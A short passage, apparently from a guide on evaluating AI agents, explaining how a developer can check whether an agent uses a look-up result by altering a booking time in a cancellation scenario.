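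A developer can test whether an agent uses what it looks up by changing the result the look-up returns. For example, the developer could rerun the cancellation with a booking time of 30 hours ago instead of two hours ago, while the customer still claims to have booked that morning. If no other rule allows the cancellation, an agent that uses the result will refuse, and one that ignores it will cancel anyway.
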